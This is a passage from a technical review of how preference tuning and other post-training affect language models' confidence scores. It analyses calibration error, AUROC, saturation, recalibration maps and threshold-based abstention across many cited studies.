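| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 |

Fitting a single temperature therefore removed between 42% and 60% of the error. The rest could also be due to rescaling, because a single temperature cannot correct every change of scale, and a more flexible monotone map might have removed it. Xiao and colleagues report no AUROC, so we cannot tell from their results whether the remaining error is due to rescaling. They also chose these four models for their poor calibration.

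Plaut and colleagues measured ranking for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose with model accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83, while calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy ($r = -0.21$, $p = 0.47$). For the ten most accurate models, the AUROC was above chance in 99 of 100 tests with $p < 10^{-4}$, and the researchers could use the MSP to decide when a model should abstain. More capable chat models thus rank their answers better but are not clearly better calibrated, which is what one would expect if tuning mainly rescales the probabilities.

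However, the study contains no base models, so a model with an AUROC of 0.70 after tuning could have had 0.65 or 0.80 before it. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information but does not erase it. Their data show that some information survives, but not how much there was before tuning. Accuracy also leaves a lot of variation in AUROC unexplained. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both right on about 67% of the questions, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76. Differences in tuning or pretraining could be responsible.

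For SOLAR, the largest logit before the softmax was a better signal than the MSP, with an AUROC of 0.65. For Llama 3 70B, it was much worse than the MSP, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.82. So the logits sometimes contain ranking information that the MSP lacks, but the largest logit alone does not reliably extract it.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Many instruction-tuned models showed saturation, with nearly all the probability on one answer letter, though the Mistral models mostly did not. Among the reasoning models, probabilities also collapsed in gpt-oss and Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose written reasoning compares several options.

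In Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case. With its chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's, it got 58.1% of MMLU questions right and had an ECE of 0.421 and a Brier score of 0.416. A model that gave every chosen answer a confidence of 1 would score 0.419 on both. (The paper describes these values as averages over all four options, but a four-option Brier score could not be that high at this accuracy, so they appear to cover chosen answers only.)

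Müller and colleagues write that such collapse destroys the value of the scores for individual answers. Plots of saturated scores can't establish that, because they don't show differences in the fourth decimal place. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, sorted answers by confidence, split them into tenths and listed the accuracy of each. Their starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage and GSM8K of grade-school math problems:

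| Tenth, by confidence | BoolQ, starting model | GSM8K, starting model | GSM8K, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 55.1% | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| 2nd | 64.5% | 84.0% | 94.7% |
| 4th | 79.5% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| 6th | 92.1% | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| 8th | 97.6% | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| Highest | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.9% |

In all three columns, every tenth except the lowest has an average confidence that rounds to 1.000. But on BoolQ, accuracy rises from 64.5% to 99.7% across those nine tenths. The confidences still contained information about accuracy, in differences too small to show at three decimal places, and a map fitted on the logits could have spread those differences out again.

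Saturation does more harm to scores that depend on sampling. If a model gives 97% of its probability to answers with one meaning, ten samples all agree 74% of the time, and the share of agreeing samples is then exactly 1. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that all ten samples had the same meaning on 40% of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On those questions, sampling-based scores tie, so their AUROC is 0.50 by construction. The entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no sampling, still had an AUROC of 0.60. The share of single-meaning questions varied between model families and was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B but 1.0% for Mistral-7B.

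### Evidence of damage to the ranking

The last column of the table seems to show a different kind of damage. After DPO, accuracy on GSM8K is nearly the same from the second tenth to the ninth, so confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in that range.

Xie, Liu and Yao trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three separate runs, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. All three used the same training data from seven tasks. On four classification tasks, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On GSM8K and two versions of the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it was a form of P(True), the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Supervised fine-tuning improved the confidence scores, and the table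 below shows how the other two methods affected them.

| | Starting model | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of seven tasks | 78.2% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| ECE, average | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| AUROC, average | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| AUROC, GSM8K | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.629 |
| AUROC, average of the other six | 0.812 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

ECE improved after DPO while the average AUROC got worse. The models were still almost always fully confident, but they were right more often, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. Someone who monitored only ECE would have concluded that DPO had helped the confidence score.

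GSM8K accounts for the whole fall in the average AUROC after DPO. Among the other tasks, AUROC fell on BoolQ (from 0.817 to 0.761) and rose on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark (from 0.809 to 0.850). DPO therefore didn't harm ranking in general, even for this one model.

The fall in AUROC on GSM8K is too large to be chance. It is about four standard errors, by a standard approximation with 1,319 test problems. Changes in the answers don't obviously explain it either. Errors fell from about 99 to 82, but if DPO had corrected exactly the 17 errors that were easiest to detect and changed no other answers, AUROC would have fallen only to about 0.72.

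Rounding might explain part of it, however. Xie, Liu and Yao read only the 20 most probable tokens and set the probabilities of all others to zero. Whenever "No" is not among the 20, the score is exactly 1, so all such answers tie. They don't report the number of ties. If every answer above the lowest tenth had tied, AUROC would have been about 0.60, close to the actual 0.629. Reordering would produce a flat column like this one, but so would saturation followed by rounding, which can be repaired using the full logits.

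Two problems also count against treating this experiment as a test of preference tuning. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so 0.806 is not a pre-tuning value. The preferences were also artificial, with no human judgement involved. For classification and yes-or-no judgements, the preferred response was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label. For math and trivia answers, the rejected response was an empty string, which gives the model no information about which mistakes to avoid.

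A second DPO experiment on GSM8K supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer correct worked solutions over its own incorrect ones. They then had the original and tuned models each write pass or fail verdicts on their own answers to 350 problems. The tuned model flagged 44.7% of its errors (21 of 47), down from 67.8% (40 of 59) before tuning, and wrongly flagged 10.2% of its correct answers, down from 13.4%.

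This could be a stricter threshold for flagging with no change in ranking. To check, one can discard the original model's flags at random until its false-flag rate is also 10.2%. It would then still catch 52% of its errors, or about 24 of 47. The tuned model caught 21, but a difference of three errors is well within chance. The verdicts are also written text, not token probabilities.

The clearest inversion, where higher confidence predicts a lower chance of being correct, comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This is not preference tuning, but it sharpens probabilities in a similar way. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems with different methods. They measured how concentrated the model's distribution over the first token was, before it wrote any reasoning, and tested whether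 this score predicted that the majority answer among many samples would be correct. Averaged over four math benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.594 for the starting model to 0.320 after reinforcement learning.

Reversing the score's ranking turns an AUROC of 0.320 into 0.680, which is better than the starting model's 0.594. The score therefore still carried information about difficulty, but it ranked problems in the wrong order. On the largest benchmark, with 500 problems, AUROC was 0.255, far below the chance level of 0.5. Two of the other benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so their values are much less certain.

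The same model's confidence was useful once it had finished reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and took a majority vote among the most confident tenth. Average accuracy rose to 62.8%, from 57.4% with all solutions. The same filter lowered accuracy for the versions trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. One model's confidence score can therefore be inverted at the start of a response and good at the end, so a claim that training ruined its confidence would be wrong unless it specified where the score came from. The first token of a solution is also usually an opening word rather than part of the answer, so this inversion is weak evidence about the MSP on an answer letter.

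### Which training stage is responsible

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute most of the damage to instruction tuning, the supervised stage before RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 GPT-generated instructions and responses, and ECE rose on all three of their tasks. Fine-tuning on human-written conversations harmed calibration less. Further training the Alpaca model with RLHF, using PPO, did not significantly worsen ECE, even after three epochs.

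The study's own results suggest another reason RLHF appeared harmless. To save memory, the researchers ran it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In the instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had greatly reduced the damage to calibration compared with full fine-tuning, so RLHF may have looked harmless because of the training method rather than the training data. The preference labels came from GPT-4. The study measured confidence only with ECE, so it leaves open what happened to the ranking of answers by confidence.

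Other evidence suggests that preference tuning causes a larger share of the damage. In the Tülu 3 family, as described earlier, DPO accounted for a bit less than half of the rise in confident errors. Liu measured average token entropy at three stages of training one model and found 1.175 for the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. About 70% of the drop happened during DPO. However, entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, and a drop isn't a problem if the model has also become more accurate.

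The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that models trained with cross-entropy loss, including by supervised fine-tuning, will be calibrated, but it makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning. The prediction covers only questions like those in the training data, so the damage from Alpaca doesn't contradict it, since MMLU questions are not much like Alpaca's instructions. The safest reading is that both stages can sharpen probabilities, and that how much each does so depends on the data and the training method.

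### Whether the information is still in the model

If tuning erased a model's information about its own errors, no new way of reading out confidence could help. The available evidence suggests that tuning doesn't erase all of it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compares the internal activations of base and tuned models. In both, a single direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones. The two directions are very similar, and the base model's direction also works for steering the tuned model. This doesn't prove that the tuned model can still detect its own errors, since false statements written by someone else may be easier to detect than errors the model has just made.

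The same study tested whether *entropy neurons* explain the change in confidence. These neurons adjust how sharp the output distribution is, with little effect on which token is most likely. If they were responsible, tuning would work much like a change of temperature. They could not explain the change, so the simplest mechanical version of the rescaling account is probably wrong for the models in the study.

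In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), first-token probability predicts success on GSM8K for the base version of Gemma 4 31B but not for the instruction-tuned version. The base model's solutions were less often correct when the experimenters forced it to start with a less probable token. The tuned model gives its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, but its solutions are almost equally often correct with any of the twenty. The tuned model may not have lost information, because it may have become good enough to solve the problem from any starting point, leaving no difference in success for the probability to predict. The experiment also compares different first tokens for the same question, while AUROC on a benchmark with one answer per question compares answers to different questions.

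### Why the two models need the same answers

None of these experiments reports AUROC for a fixed set of answers scored by the same model before and after preference tuning. Letting each version score its own answers is easier, but it makes several effects hard to separate.

The versions make different mistakes, which can move AUROC even if the scoring has not changed, as in the earlier ten-answer example.

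A chat model's confidence also depends on who seems to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six instruction-tuned models the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, and asked for their confidence in it. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. A base model with a plain prompt has no such turns, and Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's. When a base model and a chat model are compared on their own answers, this bias therefore affects only the chat model.

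Changing the prompt's wording can change AUROC by more than DPO did on any task in Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five instruction-tuned models on four datasets and their correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text before the answer. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The score's average AUROC was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and a recalibration map fitted in one context did not transfer to the other.

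Most of the change came from the instruction and little from the position of the answer. The effect was weaker in base models, where the AUROC comparison changed clearly in 12 of 20 combinations, against 17 for the tuned models. It was also much smaller, about 0.04, when the models chose a letter from listed options. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) likewise found that answers varied more between paraphrases of a question in Llama 2's chat version than in its base version. Testing with a single prompt format can therefore make a tuned model look worse, or better, for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

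The way a confidence score is defined can make it appear inverted, with wrong answers tending to score higher than right ones. On BoolQ, the raw probability Gemma 3 4B gave its chosen label had an AUROC of 0.457, below chance. When Xie, Liu and Yao divided it by the total probability of the valid labels, the AUROC was 0.788. The raw probability is low when the model puts probability on words that are not valid labels, which has little to do with whether the chosen label is right.

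### A test for the kind of damage

A fair test can avoid these problems with five steps:

1. Collect answers from both the base and the tuned model, label them, and have both models score every answer. Using answers from only one model would favour it. Kim and Kang found that an answer generated under a given prompt scored 0.187 higher there than an answer to the same question from another prompt.
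2. Score the tuned model both with and without its chat template, using the same instruction text as for the base model, and normalize over the valid labels if the questions are multiple-choice.
3. Compare the two AUROCs with a paired interval. Draw questions at random with replacement, compute both AUROCs on the same draw, record the difference, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.
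4. Recalibrate both scores and compare their Brier scores, once with isotonic regression and once with a flexible map that can decrease. Use *cross-fitting*, in which the answers are split into, say, five parts and the map for each part comes from the other four. Answers to the same question must stay in the same part.
5. Count exact ties in both sets of scores, and repeat the comparison with scores computed from the full logits.

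Pairing matters because the effects may be small. With 1,000 answers, 70% of them correct, and an AUROC near 0.80, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.014, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.020. If both models score the same answers and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.009. A drop of 0.02, the size of the average change after DPO in Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, would be just detectable with paired estimates but not with independent ones.

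The fourth step separates changes of scale from changes in refinement loss, which ECE cannot do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come close to a fixed-answer design in one experiment, in which base and tuned models gave P(True) for all four options of each MMLU question. Tuning raised the ECE of Gemma 3 4B from 0.021 to 0.578, even without the chat template. But the base model's Brier score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.1875 that a constant score of 25% on every option would get. The base model was well calibrated because it gave nearly every option about the same low score, so tuning had almost no ranking to destroy.

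Llama 3.1 70B shows the opposite. Its base version had a Brier score of 0.099 on the same task, far better than a constant prediction. Without the chat template, the tuned version had a Brier score of 0.103 and an ECE of 0.074. Its refinement loss is at most the Brier score minus the squared ECE, or 0.097, so its P(True) still separated right options from wrong ones well. With the template, the Brier score rose to 0.183, but the published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the increase came from a change in the scale of the probabilities.

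The results of the test point to different kinds of damage:

| Damage | AUROC after tuning | Brier score after isotonic regression | Brier score after a flexible map | Exact ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Same | Same | Same | No more than before |
| Saturation with rounding | Lower, but recovers with full logits | Higher | Higher | Many more |
| Inversion | Lower | Higher | Same | No more than before |
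| Reordering or information loss | Usually lower | Higher | Higher | No more than before |

Distinguishing reordering from information loss requires more than the score. One test is to train a small classifier on each model's internal activations to predict which of the fixed answers are right, then evaluate it on new questions. If the tuned model's classifier does as well as the base model's, the information is still there and a better signal can use it. If it does worse, tuning may have erased some of the information or stored it in a form that a small classifier cannot read.

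## Stated confidence after recalibration

A recalibration map can only preserve an order that the confidence scores already have. Stated confidence often has little order to preserve, because tuned models tend to write the same few high numbers after both right and wrong answers. A map can still make these numbers well calibrated, but the result may be hardly more useful than assigning the model's average accuracy to every answer.

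### The first results for RLHF models

In 2023, stated confidence seemed to avoid the overconfidence of tuned models' token probabilities. Tian and colleagues compared the two in five chat models, using agreement among ten sampled answers as a proxy for token probability. With their simplest prompt, which asked for one guess and the probability that it was correct, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling.

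They noted that ECE ignores discrimination, so they also measured the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. Their tables label it "AUC", but it is not AUROC. The first number in each cell is for sampling and the second for stated confidence:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.869, 0.879 | 0.752, 0.744 | 0.418, 0.545 |
| GPT-4 | 0.950, 0.937 | 0.820, 0.843 | 0.462, 0.622 |
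| Claude 1 | 0.915, 0.839 | 0.786, 0.663 | 0.418, 0.411 |
| Claude 2 | 0.882, 0.903 | 0.762, 0.776 | 0.319, 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.865, 0.793 | 0.707, 0.648 | 0.407, 0.502 |

Stated confidence had the larger area in only 8 of the 15 cases. On TriviaQA and SciQ, it gained at most 0.023 and lost as much as 0.123. Its gains on TruthfulQA were much larger but are hard to interpret, because the area also rises with accuracy and the two methods can give different answers to the same question.

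For Claude 1 on TruthfulQA, the Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.204 for stated confidence and 0.335 for sampling, although the areas under the curve were almost equal. A large improvement can therefore come from the scale of the confidence scores alone. The 2023 study is good evidence that stated confidence was better calibrated in these models, but not that it was better at identifying errors.

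### A few high numbers

Later studies looked at which confidence values models state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a large set of math problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at high values just as right ones did. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration did not remove this pattern.

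In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two models never stated one below 50%. When the models chose from ten verbal categories instead of giving a percentage, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven.

A simple bound shows what this concentration costs. Suppose a share $h$ of the wrong answers has the highest score in use. No correct answer can score above them, so a correct answer can at best tie with them, and

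$$\mathrm{AUROC} \leq 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

If 90% of the wrong answers have a confidence of 100, AUROC is at most 0.55. A non-decreasing map cannot raise it above that limit, because those answers will still share the highest confidence.

In Cacioli's experiment, AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and most of the ranking came from the few answers with confidence below the ceiling. Cacioli concludes that "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted." This is correct for tied answers, but an AUROC of 0.683 means that at least one model's stated confidence had some tendency to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and a recalibration map could preserve that ordering. Similarly, Qwen3-8B averaged an AUROC of 0.72 over eight math benchmarks, despite an average ECE of 0.34.

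Concentration also does less harm when the common values appear at different rates on right and wrong answers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports that three confidence values accounted for 85% of GPT-5.2's answers on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, yet its AUROC was 0.88. The paper's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to accept. The model stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of answers and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% overall. If these proportions held in every dataset, about 65% of its wrong answers would be at 100 and AUROC could not exceed 0.67, but the paper reports 0.79. Either the datasets differ greatly or one of the numbers is wrong.

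Some recent models use the whole scale. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidence widely and was right more often at higher values. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave almost only values near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its Brier score was 0.367, against 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test makes it somewhat easier than usual to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a quarter of its questions can't be answered without having seen a particular place or event, and the better models gave these a confidence of about 25%.

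### Recalibrating four small models

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, recalibrated stated confidence as a baseline for their own training method. They gave four instruction-tuned models 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Each model had to state its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and rescaled the result to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. This score creates fewer ties than the written digit would, but it requires access to token probabilities.

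They then fitted temperature scaling and Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation. The "constant" column, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, gives the Brier score of a model that uses its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Map | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 0.170 | 0.510 | 0.292 | 0.244 | |
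| | Temperature, 17.6 | 0.047 | 0.504 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.44–0.56 |
| | Platt | 0.021 | 0.481 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Gemma 2-2B | None | 0.256 | 0.558 | 0.314 | 0.250 | |
| | Temperature, 11.2 | 0.047 | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.41–0.59 |
| | Platt | 0.035 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | None | 0.251 | 0.600 | 0.275 | 0.222 | |
| | Temperature, 3.4 | 0.047 | 0.583 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.29–0.71 |
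| | Platt | 0.052 | 0.585 | 0.216 | 0.222 | 0.16–0.69 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 0.225 | 0.684 | 0.258 | 0.229 | |
| | Temperature, 2.8 | 0.080 | 0.681 | 0.213 | 0.229 | 0.35–0.74 |
| | Platt | 0.063 | 0.677 | 0.206 | 0.229 | 0.02–0.75 |

After temperature scaling, Llama 3.2-3B had a lower ECE than Llama 3.1-8B, but it did worse on the measures in the other columns.

For Llama 3.2-3B, the fitted temperature was 17.6, which turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.54. ECE fell by almost three quarters, but the Brier score was 0.250, the same as for a model that states 50% after every answer. The remaining ECE is consistent with nearly constant scores, since a score of about 0.53 leaves a gap of 0.047 from the accuracy of 0.576. Platt scaling can also shift the scores, so it moved them close to 0.576 and matched the Brier score of a constant 0.576.

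The original AUROC was 0.510, so the scores contained almost no discriminative information to destroy, although Hedna and colleagues write that both maps achieved their low ECE by destroying it. The fitted map squeezed the scores together because they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A version of P(True) had an AUROC of 0.694 on the same questions, so the model itself contained more information than the scores did.

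A moderate temperature of 2.8 was enough to recalibrate Llama 3.1-8B, and its AUROC stayed near 0.68. After Platt scaling, its Brier score was 0.206, about 10% below that of a constant prediction. Both Llama models had worse raw Brier scores than the constant prediction, so the usefulness of Llama 3.1-8B's confidence scores became clear only after recalibration.

### What one temperature cannot reach

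Temperature scaling of a single confidence score $c$ divides its log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, by $T$. This moves scores toward 0.5 but never past it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves what this means for weak, overconfident models. If every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy $a$ is below 0.5, then for every temperature

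$$\mathrm{ECE} > 0.5 - a$$

Shen tested eleven models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, fitting each map on 200 questions. In eight of the 22 model-dataset combinations, the best temperature was at the upper limit of the search, and ECE was close to the theoretical minimum for temperature scaling. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.631 to 0.283, just above the minimum of 0.276, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060. AUROC was 0.477, so even the Platt-scaled score could not identify errors.

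Across all 22 combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. High accuracy did not guarantee good discrimination. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination and hardly changed with model size. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence.

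Isotonic regression achieved an ECE similar to Platt scaling's but made the concentration worse. On average, it merged about 20 distinct confidence values into 5, and in the worst cases into one.

### Why AUROC fell slightly

In Hedna and colleagues' experiment, AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.029 in all eight combinations of model and map. A single strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged however overconfident the model is, so their description of such losses as "an inherent cost of recalibrating overconfident models" cannot be right for that kind of map.

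A likely explanation is the cross-validation, although this is an inference from the published numbers. Each fold of 400 answers has its own map, fitted on the other 1,600, and every map may preserve the order within its fold. But if a single AUROC was calculated over all 2,000 answers, about 80% of the pairs contain answers from different folds, which went through different maps.

Suppose the temperature is 20 in one fold and 13 in another. A confidence of 0.90 in the first fold becomes 0.527, and a confidence of 0.85 in the second becomes 0.533, so the order reverses. When most scores lie in a narrow band, small differences between the maps can reorder many pairs.

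The ranges in the table suggest that the temperatures differed between folds. The original scores cannot exceed 0.95, so a temperature of 17.6 would give Llama 3.2-3B a maximum of 0.54. The reported maximum is 0.56, which requires a temperature of about 13 or less in at least one fold. The same calculation for Gemma 2-2B gives a temperature below 9 in at least one fold, compared with the reported 11.2.

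Platt scaling can do more damage because its slope can be negative, which reverses the order of the scores. If the original AUROC is close to 0.5, chance differences between the folds can easily change the slope's sign. Reversing all of Llama 3.2-3B's scores would lower its AUROC from 0.510 to 0.490, so reversal alone does not explain the reported 0.481.

Nearly constant scores can also push the pooled AUROC below 0.5. When one fold happens to contain more correct answers, the other four contain fewer, so a map fitted on those four tends to give answers in the first fold slightly lower scores. With random folds of 400 answers and an accuracy of 57.6%, a constant fitted separately for each fold has an expected pooled AUROC of about 0.48. The Platt scaling result is therefore what one would expect from scores with almost no information, even if no slope was negative.

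Calculating AUROC separately within each fold, before and after recalibration, would test this explanation. Temperature scaling should leave each fold's AUROC unchanged, apart from rounding. If Platt scaling fitted a negative slope in a fold, that fold's AUROC would change from $A$ to $1 - A$.

### An inversion behind an average

The pooled AUROC of 0.510 for Llama 3.2-3B also hides large differences between the datasets:

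| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.472 | 0.565 |
| MMLU | 0.562 | 0.601 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.726 | 0.568 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.544 | 0.301 |

On TruthfulQA, AUROC was 0.301, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. With 500 questions, this is more than eight standard errors below 0.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A single increasing map leaves the inversion in place. A decreasing map would raise AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.699 but would harm the ranking on the other three datasets. Separate maps for different types of question could correct the inversion if the software can identify each question's type.

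However, the inversion may come from the benchmark. Shen found that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA lists the correct option first in all 817 questions, and shuffled the options before testing. If Hedna and colleagues kept the original order, a model that picks the first option when unsure would be right most often when its confidence was lowest.

Shen's results for the same model fit this explanation. With shuffled options, Llama 3.2-3B had an accuracy of 41.6% and an AUROC of 0.468, which is close to chance rather than strongly inverted. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also used different prompts and read the confidence differently. For Llama 3.1-8B, they found the same accuracy, 51%, but AUROCs of 0.669 and 0.519. Anyone who finds an inversion should therefore shuffle the options and test again before fitting a decreasing map, since a map that corrects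 for option order will fail when the order changes.

### What to report about a repair

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares recalibration methods only by ECE. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. The Platt result is excellent, but setting the confidence of every answer to the average accuracy could have achieved about the same ECE. Three further results would distinguish a useful repair from one that gives every answer the same confidence.

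Comparing AUROC before and after recalibration shows whether the scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones and whether recalibration preserved that ranking. The simplest design fits one recalibration map on one set of answers and evaluates it on another. With cross-validation, researchers should calculate AUROC within each fold and then average the results. They should also report results for each dataset, since a pooled value can hide an inverted ranking in one of them. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) comes closer to this standard. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it reports calibration error and a measure of discrimination on each of three datasets, before and after four recalibration methods, with 95% intervals.

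A model's Brier score should be compared with $a(1-a)$, the score it would get by always stating its accuracy $a$ as its confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compared every model with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.12 would beat 0.1875, even though a constant confidence of 90% would give it a better score of 0.09. Their human tester was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. A constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the tester's confidence was more informative than the comparison with 0.1875 suggests.

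The range of the repaired scores shows how much they can possibly tell answers apart. For a perfectly calibrated score $S$, the decomposition of the Brier score simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-Y)^2\big] = a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}(S)$$

The improvement over the constant therefore equals the variance of the scores. Scores within a range of width $w$ have a variance of at most $w^2/4$. After Platt scaling, Llama 3.2-3B's scores lay between 0.56 and 0.61, so even with perfect calibration they could improve the Brier score by no more than about 0.0006. A few extreme scores can produce a wide range, so a wide range does not guarantee an improvement, and the standard deviation is worth reporting as well. For Llama 3.1-8B, the improvement of 0.023 after Platt scaling would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.15 if calibration were perfect.

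## When a better scale is enough for a decision

A program that withholds doubtful answers compares each confidence score with a threshold. If the scores are too high, it releases answers it should have withheld. Recalibration can correct this without changing the ranking of the answers, so it can help with decisions that depend on the confidence values but not with those that depend only on their order.

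### The abstention rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and silence earns 0. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, giving it earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. Answering is therefore better than silence when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 2$, the threshold is 2/3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the same rule in benchmark instructions, but starts from the threshold $t$ and sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 0.75 then requires a penalty of 3, although the preprint gives 2, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

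In the ten-answer example, both raw scores, 0.99 and 0.90, are above the threshold of 2/3, so the program gives all ten answers and gets $6 - 2 \times 4 = -2$ points. After recalibration the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so it gives only the five answers with the higher score and gets $4 - 2 \times 1 = +2$. Moving the threshold on the raw score to 0.95 keeps the same five answers and also gets +2. The maximum is 6 points, for giving only the six correct answers. Neither a recalibration map nor a new threshold can get closer to that maximum, because answers with the same score are either all given or all withheld. Getting closer would require a score that ranks the answers better.

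*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that recalibrating a score and applying the threshold derived from the gains and losses gives the best decisions possible from that score alone. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, a suitable threshold on the raw score does equally well. The paper also shows that where miscalibration leads to the wrong decision, each answer loses $(1+c)\,|C - t|$ points on average, where $C$ is the accuracy at that score and $t$ is the correct threshold. For the five answers at 0.90, this is $3 \times (0.667 - 0.4) = 0.8$ points each, or 4 in total, which is the whole difference between −2 and +2.

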